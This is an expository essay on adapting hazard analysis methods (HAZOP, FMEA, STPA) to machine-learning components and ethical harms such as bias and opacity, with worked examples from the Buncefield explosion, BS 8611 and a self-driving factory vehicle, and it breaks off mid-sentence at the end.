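# Hazard Analysis for Safety-Critical AI Systems, Including Bias and Explanation Failures

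## Hazard analysis and what machine learning changes

Hazard analysis is a structured search, before a system goes into use, for ways it could cause harm. Engineers use it for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, chemical plants, railway signalling and radiotherapy machines, whose failure or misuse can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. Much of the later safety work depends on this search, because a team can only design against, test for and warn about dangers it has thought of. Three methods recur in work on AI: HAZOP (hazard and operability study), FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Their inventors developed them for plants, weapons and control systems that people had specified in writing. Cars, medical scanners and drones now contain machine-learning components, which get their behaviour from training data, and all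 three methods fit these components less well.

### The basic terms

An overfilled fuel tank illustrates these terms. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which British regulators published after the criminal trials ended, describes what happened. Three alarms relied on the same gauge that measured the tank's level. At 3:05 in the morning the gauge's reading froze while the tank kept filling, so none of the alarms could sound. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it was inoperable because it lacked a padlock. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour formed a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after six. The accident injured over 40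 people and killed nobody.

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for committees that draft safety standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. At Buncefield, the harm was the injuries, the burnt tanks and the polluted groundwater.

ISO/IEC defines a *hazard* as any potential source of harm, so the petrol itself would count. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, use the word more narrowly, for a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. An example is "The tank holds more petrol than it can contain." The narrower meaning is more useful for design work, since a depot cannot do without petrol but can avoid overfilling. It also separates what designers control from what they don't, such as the still air that let the cloud gather that night.

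A *cause* is whatever brings the hazard about. The frozen gauge was one cause. An underlying cause was that neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor had dealt with the gauge, which had been sticking on and off since a service in August.

A *safeguard* prevents a hazard, detects it or limits its consequences. The alarms, the switch and the retaining wall around the tank were all safeguards. ISO/IEC recommend removing the danger by design first, then adding guards and protective devices, and relying on information for users last, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. At Tank 912, a protective device depended on information for users. The switch needed the padlock to hold its check lever in the working position, but the supplier never made this clear, and the installers seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device.

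*Severity* is how bad the harm would be, *likelihood* is how probable that harm is, and *risk* combines the two. The UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, cites a European scale with four grades of severity, from injuries that first aid can treat to lasting damage or death. Likelihood depends on the chance of a spill, who is exposed and whether they can get away. The industrial estate next to the depot was nearly empty early on a Sunday, so few people there were exposed.

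*Remaining risk* (ISO/IEC call it residual risk) is the risk left once the safeguards are in place. It is never zero. In this usage, "safe" means only that the remaining risk is tolerable under society's current values.

### HAZOP

HAZOP grew out of a study of a new phenol plant at the British chemical company ICI in the early 1960s. Three people met three days a week for four months to carry out the study, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) dates the first trial of the finished method to 1968.

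As IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) describes it, a team drawn from several disciplines goes through a design part by part under a study leader, looking for deviations from the design intent. Guide words supply the prompts. The team pairs a word such as NO, MORE, LESS or LATE with a property such as flow, pressure or level, and asks what could produce that deviation and what would follow. A team studying Tank 912 might have written this row:

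| Function | Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank to its set level, then stop | MORE | Level rises above the set level | Gauge reading freezes while petrol still flows in | Petrol spills from the vents; vapour ignites | Independent switch closes the pipeline valves; retaining wall holds the spill | Check after every test that the switch is armed; add an alarm for a reading that stays flat during a delivery |

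HAZOP looks for deviations from the intended function, so if that function is itself unsafe, the team will find no deviation in a plant that performs it perfectly. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, adds that HAZOP is poorly suited to mechanical breakdowns and outside events such as ship collisions, and that a team working section by section may miss hazards that arise between sections.

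The method also depends heavily on who takes part. Crawley describes two linked water tanks on an offshore platform, one of which collapsed. The investigators had run out of explanations when, during a HAZOP of the drawings, a guide word led one of them to see that water could collect in the vent line, seal it and leave a vacuum. Crawley thinks a HAZOP before the accident would "probably not" have found this.

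### FMEA

In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) traces FMEA to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems, which aerospace engineers refined in the 1960s and NASA used on Apollo. FMEA is a bottom-up method in which analysts list the components, then the ways each can fail, then the effects of each failure on the rest of the system.

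When they also rank the failures, the method's name becomes FMECA, with a C for criticality. Thomas's sample worksheet ranks by severity and probability alone. A common industrial form uses three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection, where a high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the fault in time. Multiplying them gives a priority number. With invented scores, the gauge's row would look like this:

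| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | Reading freezes during filling | Fault remains after a service | Alarms stay silent; tank overfills unless the switch acts | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |

The product can mislead because failures of very different severity can have the same one. A failure scored 9, 2 and 5 comes to 90, and so does one scored 3, 6 and 5, though the first might kill someone and the second might be a nuisance.

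Because FMEA starts from the failure of a single component, it misses accidents that require several failures. The frozen gauge's row includes the words "unless the switch acts", so an analyst who trusts the switch will score the gauge's failure as minor, and one who trusts the gauge will do the same for the switch's failure. Both failures were necessary for the Buncefield accident. Thomas makes a second objection, that FMEA leaves out every dangerous situation in which nothing has failed, while taking up time with failures that endanger nobody.

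### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built STPA on system theory, in which safety emerges from how a system's parts interact. The handbook she wrote with John Thomas opens with accidents in which no component failed. In one, the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors falsely signalled a touchdown as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected such signals, but the software requirements left them out, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

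STPA therefore starts from losses and works down, in four steps. On the tank they would run as follows.

1. Name the losses (injury, pollution), the hazards that lead to them, and the constraints that rule the hazards out. Here H-1 is "the tank holds more petrol than it can contain", and H-2 is "pressure in the pipeline exceeds what the pipe can bear".
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to what, and on what feedback. The control-room supervisor can close the inlet valve and sees the gauge reading. The high-level switch is a second controller of the same flow.
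3. Go through each command for the four ways in which it can be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect.

For the command "close the inlet valve", the third step gives:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor leaves the valve open as the level nears the top (H-1) |
| Given when it should not be | The supervisor shuts the valve against full flow with no other tank open (H-2) |
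| Too early, too late or out of order | The supervisor shuts the valve after petrol has reached the vents (H-1) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The supervisor stops driving the valve before it has fully closed (H-1) |

The Buncefield supervisor's case was "not given", and in STPA's fourth step analysts ask why the command was missing instead of only listing broken parts. The supervisor had a false picture of the tank because the frozen reading was below every alarm level. Staff habitually relied on the alarms instead of watching the level. They also had little control over the flow rate and timing of two of the three pipelines that fed the site. Each of these reasons for the missing command calls for a different remedy.

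STPA also has gaps. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not normally show physical closeness or the spread of fire. A diagram of Tank 912 would therefore not show that its vapour could reach the neighbouring tanks. The method considers worst cases and does not estimate likelihoods. Leveson and Thomas also write that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost. That claim needs outside testing, because they developed the method and the support they cite is a set of workshop presentations.

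### What changes when a component is learned

An engineer can specify a high-level switch in one line, such as "close the valves at a given level", but nobody can write an equivalent specification for a pedestrian detector. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the similar example of specifying that there is a car in an image. Developers instead use labelled examples as the specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Where examples are missing, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms make this hard to ensure.

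*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) states that with machine learning, developers do not define the objectives directly. This causes a problem in the first column of the HAZOP worksheet, because a deviation can only be identified against a stated intent. Where the intent exists only as a collection of examples, the team has to write it down before it can begin the analysis.

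Learned components, like ordinary software, can cause harm without breaking. Ordinary software does not wear out and, as Thomas observes, always behaves the way its programmers wrote it. With machine learning, however, a developer may know that a detector misses one pedestrian in fifty at dusk and have no faulty line of code to correct. Thomas's argument against putting a probability on a software error therefore does not carry over, since he reasons that anyone who knows of the error should simply fix it. The National Academies expect that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers must plan around its errors. They mention a classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. It was working as trained, so its developers would have learned nothing from an FMEA row reading "classifier fails."

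Performance also varies with the input, which undermines the idea of a single failure rate. Distance, darkness, rain and fog all degrade vision systems, and learning methods tend to gain accuracy on common cases by making more errors on rare ones. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog. If fog makes up 1% of its encounters, its overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%. If the same vehicle moves to a coast where fog makes up 20% of encounters, the rate becomes 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%, which is roughly ten times higher even though the detector has not changed. The figure in the occurrence column therefore depends on the conditions in which the vehicle operates.

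The move to the coast is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a component learned from and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install in one that serves veterans or a rural population. Shift also occurs when the training data came from a simulator or never covered part of the intended operating conditions, and when something appears that was in nobody's data, such as a new type of vehicle. The remedy is to collect new examples and retrain, but retraining in effect produces a different component, which the old worksheet may no longer describe.

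Safeguards have the same weakness. A car designed for clear days on motorways needs some way to tell when it has left those conditions, and if it uses a learned vision system to recognise fog, that check will also make errors. At Buncefield, three alarms that looked like separate layers of protection all depended on one gauge. A fog detector and a pedestrian detector that share a camera and similar training data could similarly fail together. Detecting novelty is no more dependable, because networks tend to learn only the features their training task required, and a new object may differ in other features.

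Some learned components cannot be divided into parts that an analyst can examine. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to turn observations directly into actions, with no separate modules for perception, planning and motor control. FMEA relies on such modules. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard STPA also has difficulty, because it examines commands one at a time in their contexts. For a learned controller, that would mean searching every combination of situation and action, which soon becomes impossible to compute. Critical failures may also occur in situations that the system never encountered in training. *RL-STPA* instead splits a mission into phases and tests each one under disturbances such as wind and sensor noise. It demonstrates this method on a single modelled delivery drone and offers no formal guarantee.

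So far, practitioners have kept the old methods and adapted them. Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, University of York guidance on self-driving cars, names HAZOP and STPA as the two most common choices. It reports that FMEA, brainstorming and checklists have not proved particularly effective, mainly because a car meets so many different situations. It also illustrates the labour involved with an automated lane-centring system. Analysts applied seven guide words to 24 of the system's functions and found 113 hazardous malfunctions, while an STPA of the same system listed over 1,000 causal factors. Those totals count different things, so they do not show that STPA found more hazards.

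McDermid and colleagues argue that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems but that the methods need supplementing, for example with a HAZOP whose deviations reflect the ways learned perception fails. Their article concentrates on physical harm. But a component that errs more on cases rare in its training data may also err more on some groups of people, which raises the question of whether hazard analysis should cover unfair treatment.

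## When an ethical failure counts as a hazard

ISO/IEC defines harm in terms of people's health, property and the environment. Deception, humiliation or unfair treatment by a machine therefore counts as harm only if it also damages someone's health or property. Robot safety standards have a similar emphasis. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, quotes researchers who question whether those standards are enough for therapeutic robots, which deal with patients mostly through social contact. The British Standards Institution has tried to fill this gap with BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots.

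### The definitions in BS 8611

BSI published the first edition of its standard *Robots and robotic devices* in April 2016 and withdrew it in March 2023 in favour of a second. Winfield and Winkle (2020) quote three of the first edition's definitions in *RoboTed*. An *ethical harm* is "anything likely to compromise" people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. An *ethical hazard* is anything that could cause such harm. *Ethical risk* is the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The standard's examples of ethical harm include stress, embarrassment, addiction, deception and humiliation.

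BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), a summary of the second edition, mentions changes to the table of hazards and the clauses on ethical guidelines and verification, but not to the definitions, so these are probably unchanged. According to the summary, physical hazards imply ethical ones. A trade-press article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, explains that most physical dangers also cause fear and stress.

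The standard's definition of harm doesn't clearly separate harm from hazard, which matters when filling in a worksheet. "Anything likely to compromise" well-being describes a cause of damage more than the damage itself, and the standard lists deception as both a harm and a hazard. The website Stories and Computing links hazards more closely to the system, defining a hazard as an event, property or characteristic of the system that could lead to ethical harm.

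RoboTed, a fictional teddy bear that Winfield and Winkle invented as a test case, helps to distinguish a hazard from the harm it causes. The bear has cameras for eyes, an internet connection, a chatbot and a child-minder mode that lets parents listen, watch and speak through it. The hazard is that the child cannot tell which mode the toy is in. The harm occurs when she confides in the bear, not knowing that her parents are listening. She may also tell the bear something she wants her parents to know but is too embarrassed to tell them directly, when they are not listening.

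Winfield and Winkle count 20 hazards in the 2016 edition, in four groups. The main headings are these:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Societal | Loss of trust; deception, intended or not; anthropomorphisation (treating the robot as if it were human); loss of privacy and confidentiality; lack of respect for cultural diversity; robot addiction; effects on employment |
| Application | Misuse; use for purposes the robot does not suit; dehumanisation of people in their dealings with robots; misplaced "trust" of a human by a robot; a self-learning system that exceeds its remit |
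| Commercial and financial | Appropriation of legal responsibility and authority; employment issues; unequal access; learning by robots with some autonomy; lack of informed consent |
| Environmental | Lack of environmental awareness in the robot's design and in its operation |

The list has gaps. Winfield and Winkle had to add "lack of transparency" for RoboTed because nobody could investigate an accident without a data log. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, think that the literature covers fairness and transparency well, and that teams more often miss hazards such as systemic racial discrimination and cultural flattening, the gradual loss of differences between cultures.

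### Ethical risk as a failed responsibility

In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) object that BSI's definition concentrates on harm. They define an ethical risk as the possibility that a stakeholder connected to an AI system will fail an ethical responsibility towards another stakeholder. Stakeholders are the people and groups who affect the system or are affected by it. Douglas and colleagues assume that only humans have moral responsibility, so they do not count the AI as a stakeholder. For each risk, an analyst works out who decides on it, who benefits and who bears it. When these are different people, those who bear the risk depend on those who decide.

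Douglas and colleagues use self-driving taxis as one of their two examples. A passenger depends on the developer but has chosen to ride, and the developer owes the passenger an account of how the car performs. A pedestrian nearby also bears some risk but never chose it, and cannot stop the developer from running taxis there, short of campaigning for a ban. Douglas and colleagues call this relationship domination because only traffic laws limit the developer's power to impose the risk. In their view, the developer's duties to reduce the risk and answer for it keep dependence from becoming domination.

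Each definition covers cases that the other misses. If a robot toy breaks despite its maker's care and a child is distressed, BS 8611 would count an ethical harm, though nobody has failed in a responsibility. If a firm tests its taxis recklessly and by luck hits nobody, it may have harmed no one, but it has wronged the people it endangered. The BS 8611 definition is easier to use on a worksheet, since a team can list harms and grade them roughly. The responsibility definition identifies who has to act, but it requires prior agreement on what people owe each other. Douglas and colleagues only illustrate it and do not test whether different analysts would apply it in the same way.

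### Two routes from ethical failure to harm

An ethical failure can cause physical injury. A car's detector might miss pedestrians in dark clothing more often than others. The hazard, a car moving towards someone it has not detected, belongs in any ordinary safety analysis, and the ethical question is who bears the danger. The overall miss rate could meet a safety target even if people in dark clothing bore most of the risk, so a team has to name that group in the deviation before it will look for the cause. Misplaced trust can also lead to injury. If parents rely on RoboTed to mind a child, nobody may be near when she falls. Winfield and Winkle rated that reliance a high risk and recommended removing the child-minder mode.

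An ethical failure can also be the harm itself, even if no one is injured. For example, a care robot might film a resident who never agreed to it. If the camera works and the storage is secure, FMEA has no failed component to list. HAZOP also finds no deviation if the designers intended the robot to film, even though the resident objects to that intention.

A simple machine can also pose an ethical hazard. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, assesses Purrble, a plush toy on sale to the public that vibrates like an anxious heartbeat until a child soothes it. The toy has no network connection and does not learn. It keeps a running score, adding a point for a stroke and subtracting 20 when someone turns it upside down. The paper still lists dependency as a hazard because a child who relies on the toy may become more anxious when its batteries die,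 and this seems more likely the better the toy works.

Some cases follow both routes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. Each false accusation was an injustice in itself. Many families also went deep into debt and lost their homes, and there were forced divorces and suicides.

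### The argument for extending hazard analysis

The case for bringing such failures into hazard analysis can be set out in four steps:

1. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm.
2. Unfairness, opacity and lost autonomy are such states, or produce them.
3. These states have causes that designers can control.
4. A structured search for them, before the system goes into use, is therefore worthwhile.

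When an ethical failure causes physical injury, calling it a hazard requires no new concept of harm, and a safety engineer has little reason to object. Nearly all the controversy is about failures that cause no physical injury.

The RoboTed study supports the claim that designers can control the causes. Winfield and Winkle would stop the chatbot from saying things like "I like you", so that the child does not come to believe the bear has feelings for her. They also suggest making the bear sleep sometimes to prevent obsessive play, and building in a data logger so that accidents can be investigated. These are ordinary design changes, but the toy is imaginary and nobody has checked that they would work. Winfield and colleagues could not handle one hazard of another toy, Purrble, this way. It might disturb relationships at home, for instance in foster or adoptive families. Because circumstances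 differ so much, they proposed no safeguard and called for a fuller analysis.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a structured search finds more than a thoughtful team would find without one. Menon and Rainer point out that there is no time-proven method for identifying ethical hazards and that no law requires developers to show they have dealt with them. Teams therefore work ad hoc, if at all. That is a good reason to try a structured method, but it also means there is little experience to show that one works.

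### Wrongs that harm nobody

A well-known example in legal philosophy is an intruder who naps in a stranger's house and leaves no trace. The owner never finds out and loses nothing, yet most people would say the intruder wronged him. Secret monitoring can wrong someone in the same way. Calo (2010), in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, divides privacy harm into the distress of believing that one is being watched and the injury that follows when someone uses personal information against its subject. If a robot secretly films a resident and nobody ever opens the recording, the resident suffers neither. If a hazard has to lead to harm, this filming does not seem to qualify.

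A team can account for violations of rights by adding them to the list of losses. Under the STPA handbook, stakeholders can count any outcome they find unacceptable as a loss, so a team can list "a resident is filmed without her consent" without making any claim about her well-being. Severity is then hard to grade because there is no injury to measure. This approach is still better than broadening "harm" to cover every violation of a right. Douglas and colleagues consider that option but are wary of it because it hides cases in which a person is wronged but not harmed.

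The objection is also weaker before a system goes into use than afterwards, because a designer cannot know which recordings no one will open. A hazard only has to be capable of causing harm, and a store of secret footage can lead to blackmail or humiliation even if most of it never does.

Citron and Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* that the need to prove harm has become one of the largest obstacles to enforcing American privacy law. A worksheet that required an injury in every row would create the same problem for hazard analysis.

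### Harms that no single event marks

Loss of trust in public services and discrimination spread across thousands of decisions don't happen at a particular minute, as the Buncefield explosion did. In an invented example, a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants from one group and 3% from another. Among 100,000 good applicants from the second group, that is 1,000 extra rejections. None of the 3,000 people wrongly rejected from that group can tell whether they are among the extra 1,000, so there is no accident to investigate.

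Some harms don't come from a single event, which is an objection to methods that reason from a chain of events. Dobbe answers it with Leveson's idea of a hazard as a state the system should never be in. His example is software that predicts where crime will occur. If the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there, and developers who retrain the software on those arrests will build the imbalance in. The hazard is then a state in which the training data reflect where police patrol more than where crime occurs, which an analyst can write down and a designer can rule out. An analyst who examined only the model's outputs would miss it, so Dobbe includes the police force in the system being analysed.

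Widening the boundary can bring in harms that a manufacturer can barely influence. BS 8611 lists effects on employment, for example, but the maker of one warehouse robot has almost no control over the labour market. Dobbe would include regulators and other institutions in the analysis, but then the claim that designers control the causes holds only if those institutions count as designers too. A government department seems better placed than a manufacturer to analyse harms on that scale.

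### Disagreement about correct behaviour

A HAZOP team needs an agreed standard of correct behaviour. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 defines ethics as a "common understanding of principles that constrain and guide human behaviour", but there is no common understanding on many questions. For example, a father, his daughter and his doctor may all disagree about whether a care robot should tell the daughter that he has skipped his pills. The 2016 edition lists norms that robots should respect, such as privacy and human dignity, but gives little guidance on what to do when two of them conflict.

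EHAZOP, Menon and Rainer's adaptation of HAZOP to ethical harm, avoids the need for one correct answer by having the team compare the robot's behaviour with what the user expects of it. If the father expects silence and the daughter expects a warning, the robot will surprise one of them whatever it does, so the team has a conflict to resolve before the robot enters the house. But expectations can be too low. A resident who is used to cameras expects to be filmed, so comparing the robot's behaviour with her expectations won't reveal a problem. The team also needs another reference, such as the law or a record of what she agreed to.

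Physical safety also involves value judgements, since "safe" depends on how much risk society will tolerate. Ruling something out requires less agreement than specifying ideal behaviour. People who disagree about how strictly to police welfare fraud can still agree that the state should not ruin innocent families.

### Checklists and moral judgement

A team that has worked through 20 hazards may believe it has finished, especially if it has scored them. The UK Ministry of Justice's *How to assess whether your service is ethical* (2025) describes a table in which teams list the physical, emotional and societal consequences they want to avoid, score the chance of each and their level of concern about it, and arrive at an overall risk score. The score is useful for deciding what to discuss first, but it can be mistaken for a measurement. Winfield and Winkle note that there are no agreed measures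 for hazards such as over-trust, and their own ratings of high, medium and low are judgements.

Defenders of structured methods largely accept this. Winfield and Winkle call their assessment subjective and say it succeeds only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. They also want designers to consult users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with psychologists or social scientists helping to interpret the answers. BSI warns on its project page for the revision of *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* that the safeguards the standard proposes may not be sufficient in every situation.

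Some evidence suggests that a list can prompt thought rather than stop it. Winfield and Winkle started from BS 8611 and identified five hazards that it lacked. In Menon and Rainer's trial, all five participants found the discussion that followed the guide words the most useful part. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues combined the BS 8611 risk assessment with an "ethics canvas", a worksheet for broader reflection, to cover the social setting in which the robot would work. None of these studies compared teams with and without a list, so they do not settle whether a list makes teams complacent.

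### Three hard cases

Suppose a hospital's triage software treats two groups of patients equally well, but one group believes it ranks them lower. Menon and Rainer cite BS 8611 for the view that perceived bias can be an ethical harm whether or not the bias exists. The standard treats physical danger similarly, so a frightening near miss with a self-driving vehicle can count as harm. Calo's account of privacy also supports this view, since believing one is being watched causes anxiety even when the camera is off. Patients who distrust the software may also avoid the hospital, which can injure them.

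Patients who believe the software is biased may be wrong, and the software may not need changing. Adjusting accurate rankings to satisfy a mistaken belief could create the unfairness that people feared. Publishing the results for each group or letting patients ask for a human review is more likely to be the right remedy. A worksheet should therefore record perceived bias and measured bias as separate hazards. It should also require evidence for a finding of "perceived only", because developers will always be tempted to describe complaints that way.

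Justified unequal treatment is harder to classify. Imagine a care robot that checks hourly on a resident with a history of falls and twice a day on everyone else. Treating everyone the same would leave him in danger. *Harmless Discrimination*, a philosophical paper on what makes discrimination wrong, mentions the related criticism that anti-discrimination law fails to deal with rules that apply equally to everyone but produce unequal outcomes. Inequality alone therefore cannot be the hazard, and a better entry would be "the robot treats residents differently without a reason that the care home can state and defend".

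Hourly checks may embarrass the man even when there is a good reason for them, and under BS 8611 that embarrassment is still an ethical harm. Under Douglas and colleagues' proposed definition, the team may have nothing to record if the home has explained the checks and he has agreed to them. The BS 8611 definition seems more useful to a designer here because it keeps the team looking for a less intrusive way to do the same job.

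The last case is a correct decision that nobody can explain. The Dutch government's SyRI system built risk profiles to detect welfare and tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled it unlawful, finding that the legislation did not specify which objective facts could justify a conclusion of increased risk. Suppose such a profile flags a household that has committed fraud. The family still cannot contest the reasoning, and the official cannot tell this case from a false alarm. Douglas and colleagues would call this an accountability gap, in which an official cannot explain a decision to the people it affects. On their definition, the official fails a responsibility even when the decision is right. Whether it counts as a hazard under BS 8611 is less certain, because someone would have to show that the missing explanation damaged well-being.

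Hazard analysis takes place before a system goes into use, when nobody knows which of its outputs will be correct. This favours counting an official's reliance on outputs that no one can check as a hazard. Checking an output does not always require knowing how the model works internally. In the other example from Douglas and colleagues, an AI designs an attachment for a surgical robot to suit one patient. The surgeon may not know how the software arrived at the shape, but can confirm that the scans were right, ask the operator of the 3D printer whether the part is sound, and inspect it before operating.

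## HAZOP and FMEA adapted to machine learning

Engineers have adapted HAZOP for computer systems since the early 1990s, usually by keeping its table and changing what the guide words apply to. In software, the guide words apply to data, which can be missing, late or wrong. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) recommends analysing data as a separate item alongside hardware and software, and has added INSUFFICIENT to its guide words. Adaptations for machine learning apply guide words to training data, model confidence, perception outputs and behaviour that changes after deployment.

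### A factory vehicle

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) works through the analysis of a small self-driving flatbed vehicle that takes raw materials to machines and finished parts to the next station. The vehicle navigates with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and an AI "black box" makes every steering and speed decision. Colin Chambers works in the Science Division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE paid for the study, but it is not HSE policy. The study is conceptual, so its worksheets show what an analysis could look like rather than record a trial in a working factory.

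Four rows of the HAZOP table, slightly shortened, read as follows:

| Applied to | Guide word | Deviation | Causes | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Misinterpretation | Vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | Glare; sensor drifts out of calibration | Remote override; emergency stop buttons | Check sensor data in real time; test in all likely environments |
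| Training data quality | Bias amplification | Vehicle detects some objects, such as dark ones, less well | Too little variety in the training data | Visual alarms; reduced speed zones | Add unusual cases to the data; track detection rates |
| Model confidence | Overconfidence | Vehicle overestimates its clearance and attempts a risky manoeuvre | Nobody has properly checked the confidence scores | Human supervision; limits on where it may go | Build uncertainty estimates into path planning |
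| Algorithm state | Drift | Performance degrades and movements become erratic | Surroundings change; equipment ages | Periodic updates; performance monitoring | Detect drift in real time; adapt the controls |

Both existing safeguards in the misinterpretation row depend on a person noticing the mistake in time, so Chambers recommends an automatic check on the sensor data.

The bias row matters most to a worker in dark overalls. Reduced speed zones make collisions less harmful for everyone, but this worker is still at higher risk than a colleague in a bright vest. Tracking detection rates would expose the problem only if the team compared the rates for dark and light objects. The guide word "amplification" is slightly misleading because it suggests that the model exaggerates an imbalance in its data, but the causes Chambers lists would produce ordinary bias.

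As a hypothetical example of overconfidence, suppose the vehicle is 99% confident that it has room to pass, but is right only 90% of the time at that confidence level. Out of 100 such manoeuvres, about ten would lack the clearance, rather than the one implied by 99% confidence. A planner with accurate uncertainty estimates could slow down or wait. Chambers also suggests applying explainable AI to the confidence scores, which might help an engineer find the fault but would not by itself correct the scores.

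Drift is hard to assess with HAZOP because the team examines a design at one moment and the deviation appears months later, perhaps after someone has rearranged the shop floor. Chambers therefore wants analysts to reopen the assessment when certain triggers occur, but warns that both periodic and trigger-based reviews can miss risks that change over time. Adapting the controls, as proposed, can also make the worksheet out of date, as can retraining.

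The traditional guide words MORE and LATE describe a deviation and leave its cause open, whereas "drift" and "bias amplification" include part of the cause. This helps the plant engineers Chambers has in mind, who work alongside AI specialists but have never worked with machine learning and would not otherwise think of these causes. But one accident can fit several rows. A vehicle might miss the worker in dark overalls because of glare, poor training data or misplaced confidence, and a team that has found one explanation may stop looking. Menon and Rainer's EHAZOP leaves the causes open and looks for deviations from what users expect instead of from the design intent.

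### Multiplying the scores

Chambers also puts the vehicle through FMECA, with scores for severity, occurrence and detection. Sorted by their product, the four failures come out in this order:

| Failure | Effects | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misreads its surroundings | Wrong path; misses a person in the way | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Contaminated training data | Unpredictable behaviour; worse performance in some situations | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
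| Path planner fails to settle on an action | Poor routes; erratic movements; longer journeys | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Attacker manipulates the sensor input | Sudden stops and starts; misses a real obstacle | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

A team that worked down this list would deal with the attack last, after a planning fault whose effects include longer journeys, even though the attack has the highest severity.

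The usual objection is that these scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* gives the example of a doctor who grades patients' improvement from 1 to 5. A 4 is better than a 2, but does not mean twice the improvement. Multiplying such scores treats the gaps between them as if they had a definite size.

Suppose the severity scale labelled its top grade 20 instead of 10. The grades would still be in the same order, and the attack on the vehicle would be just as dangerous. But the product of its scores would be 20 × 2 × 8 = 320, moving it from last place to first.

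PTCOG (2026), a group of specialists in particle-beam radiotherapy, makes the same objection to the scores in its own risk assessment. For the same reason, it considers averaging several raters' scores unjustified. It also says the product of the scores is especially unreliable when severity is high and occurrence is low, as with the attack on the vehicle. The occurrence score for that attack is also hard to interpret, because an attack depends on whether somebody wants to carry one out, so two years without one are weak evidence about the third.

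*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions whether a hazard becomes less severe because people can detect it. That depends on when they detect it. An engineer who finds contaminated data before training can remove it, which lowers the risk. A supervisor who sees a vehicle heading for someone a metre away has detected the failure too late to do much about it.

The harm from multiplying the ratings depends on how a team uses the product. According to TWI, an engineering research organisation, teams usually act on design failures with a severity of 8 or 9 regardless of the product. If Chambers's team acted on every failure with a severity of 8 or more, it would deal with the attack, the misreading and the contaminated data, and would use the product only to decide the order of work.

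### When safeguards fail together

Chambers's last worksheet uses layers of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event begins, then multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. In the main scenario, drift causes a navigation error that would end in a collision 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, if nothing intervened. The target is no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. Four safeguards stand in between:

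| Safeguard | Chance of failing | Notes on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector that puts the vehicle into a safe state | 0.1 | May fail with the main AI if developers trained both on similar data |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | Depends on the operator's alertness and speed |
| Second collision-avoidance system, using lidar | 0.01 | Different sensor and algorithm make a shared failure less likely |
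| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software, but an operator has to press it |

The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, which is 1 in a million a year and ten times better than the target. This multiplication is correct only if the safeguards fail independently of one another. Chambers notes reasons to doubt that they do, but the final figure makes no allowance for them. The difference can be large:

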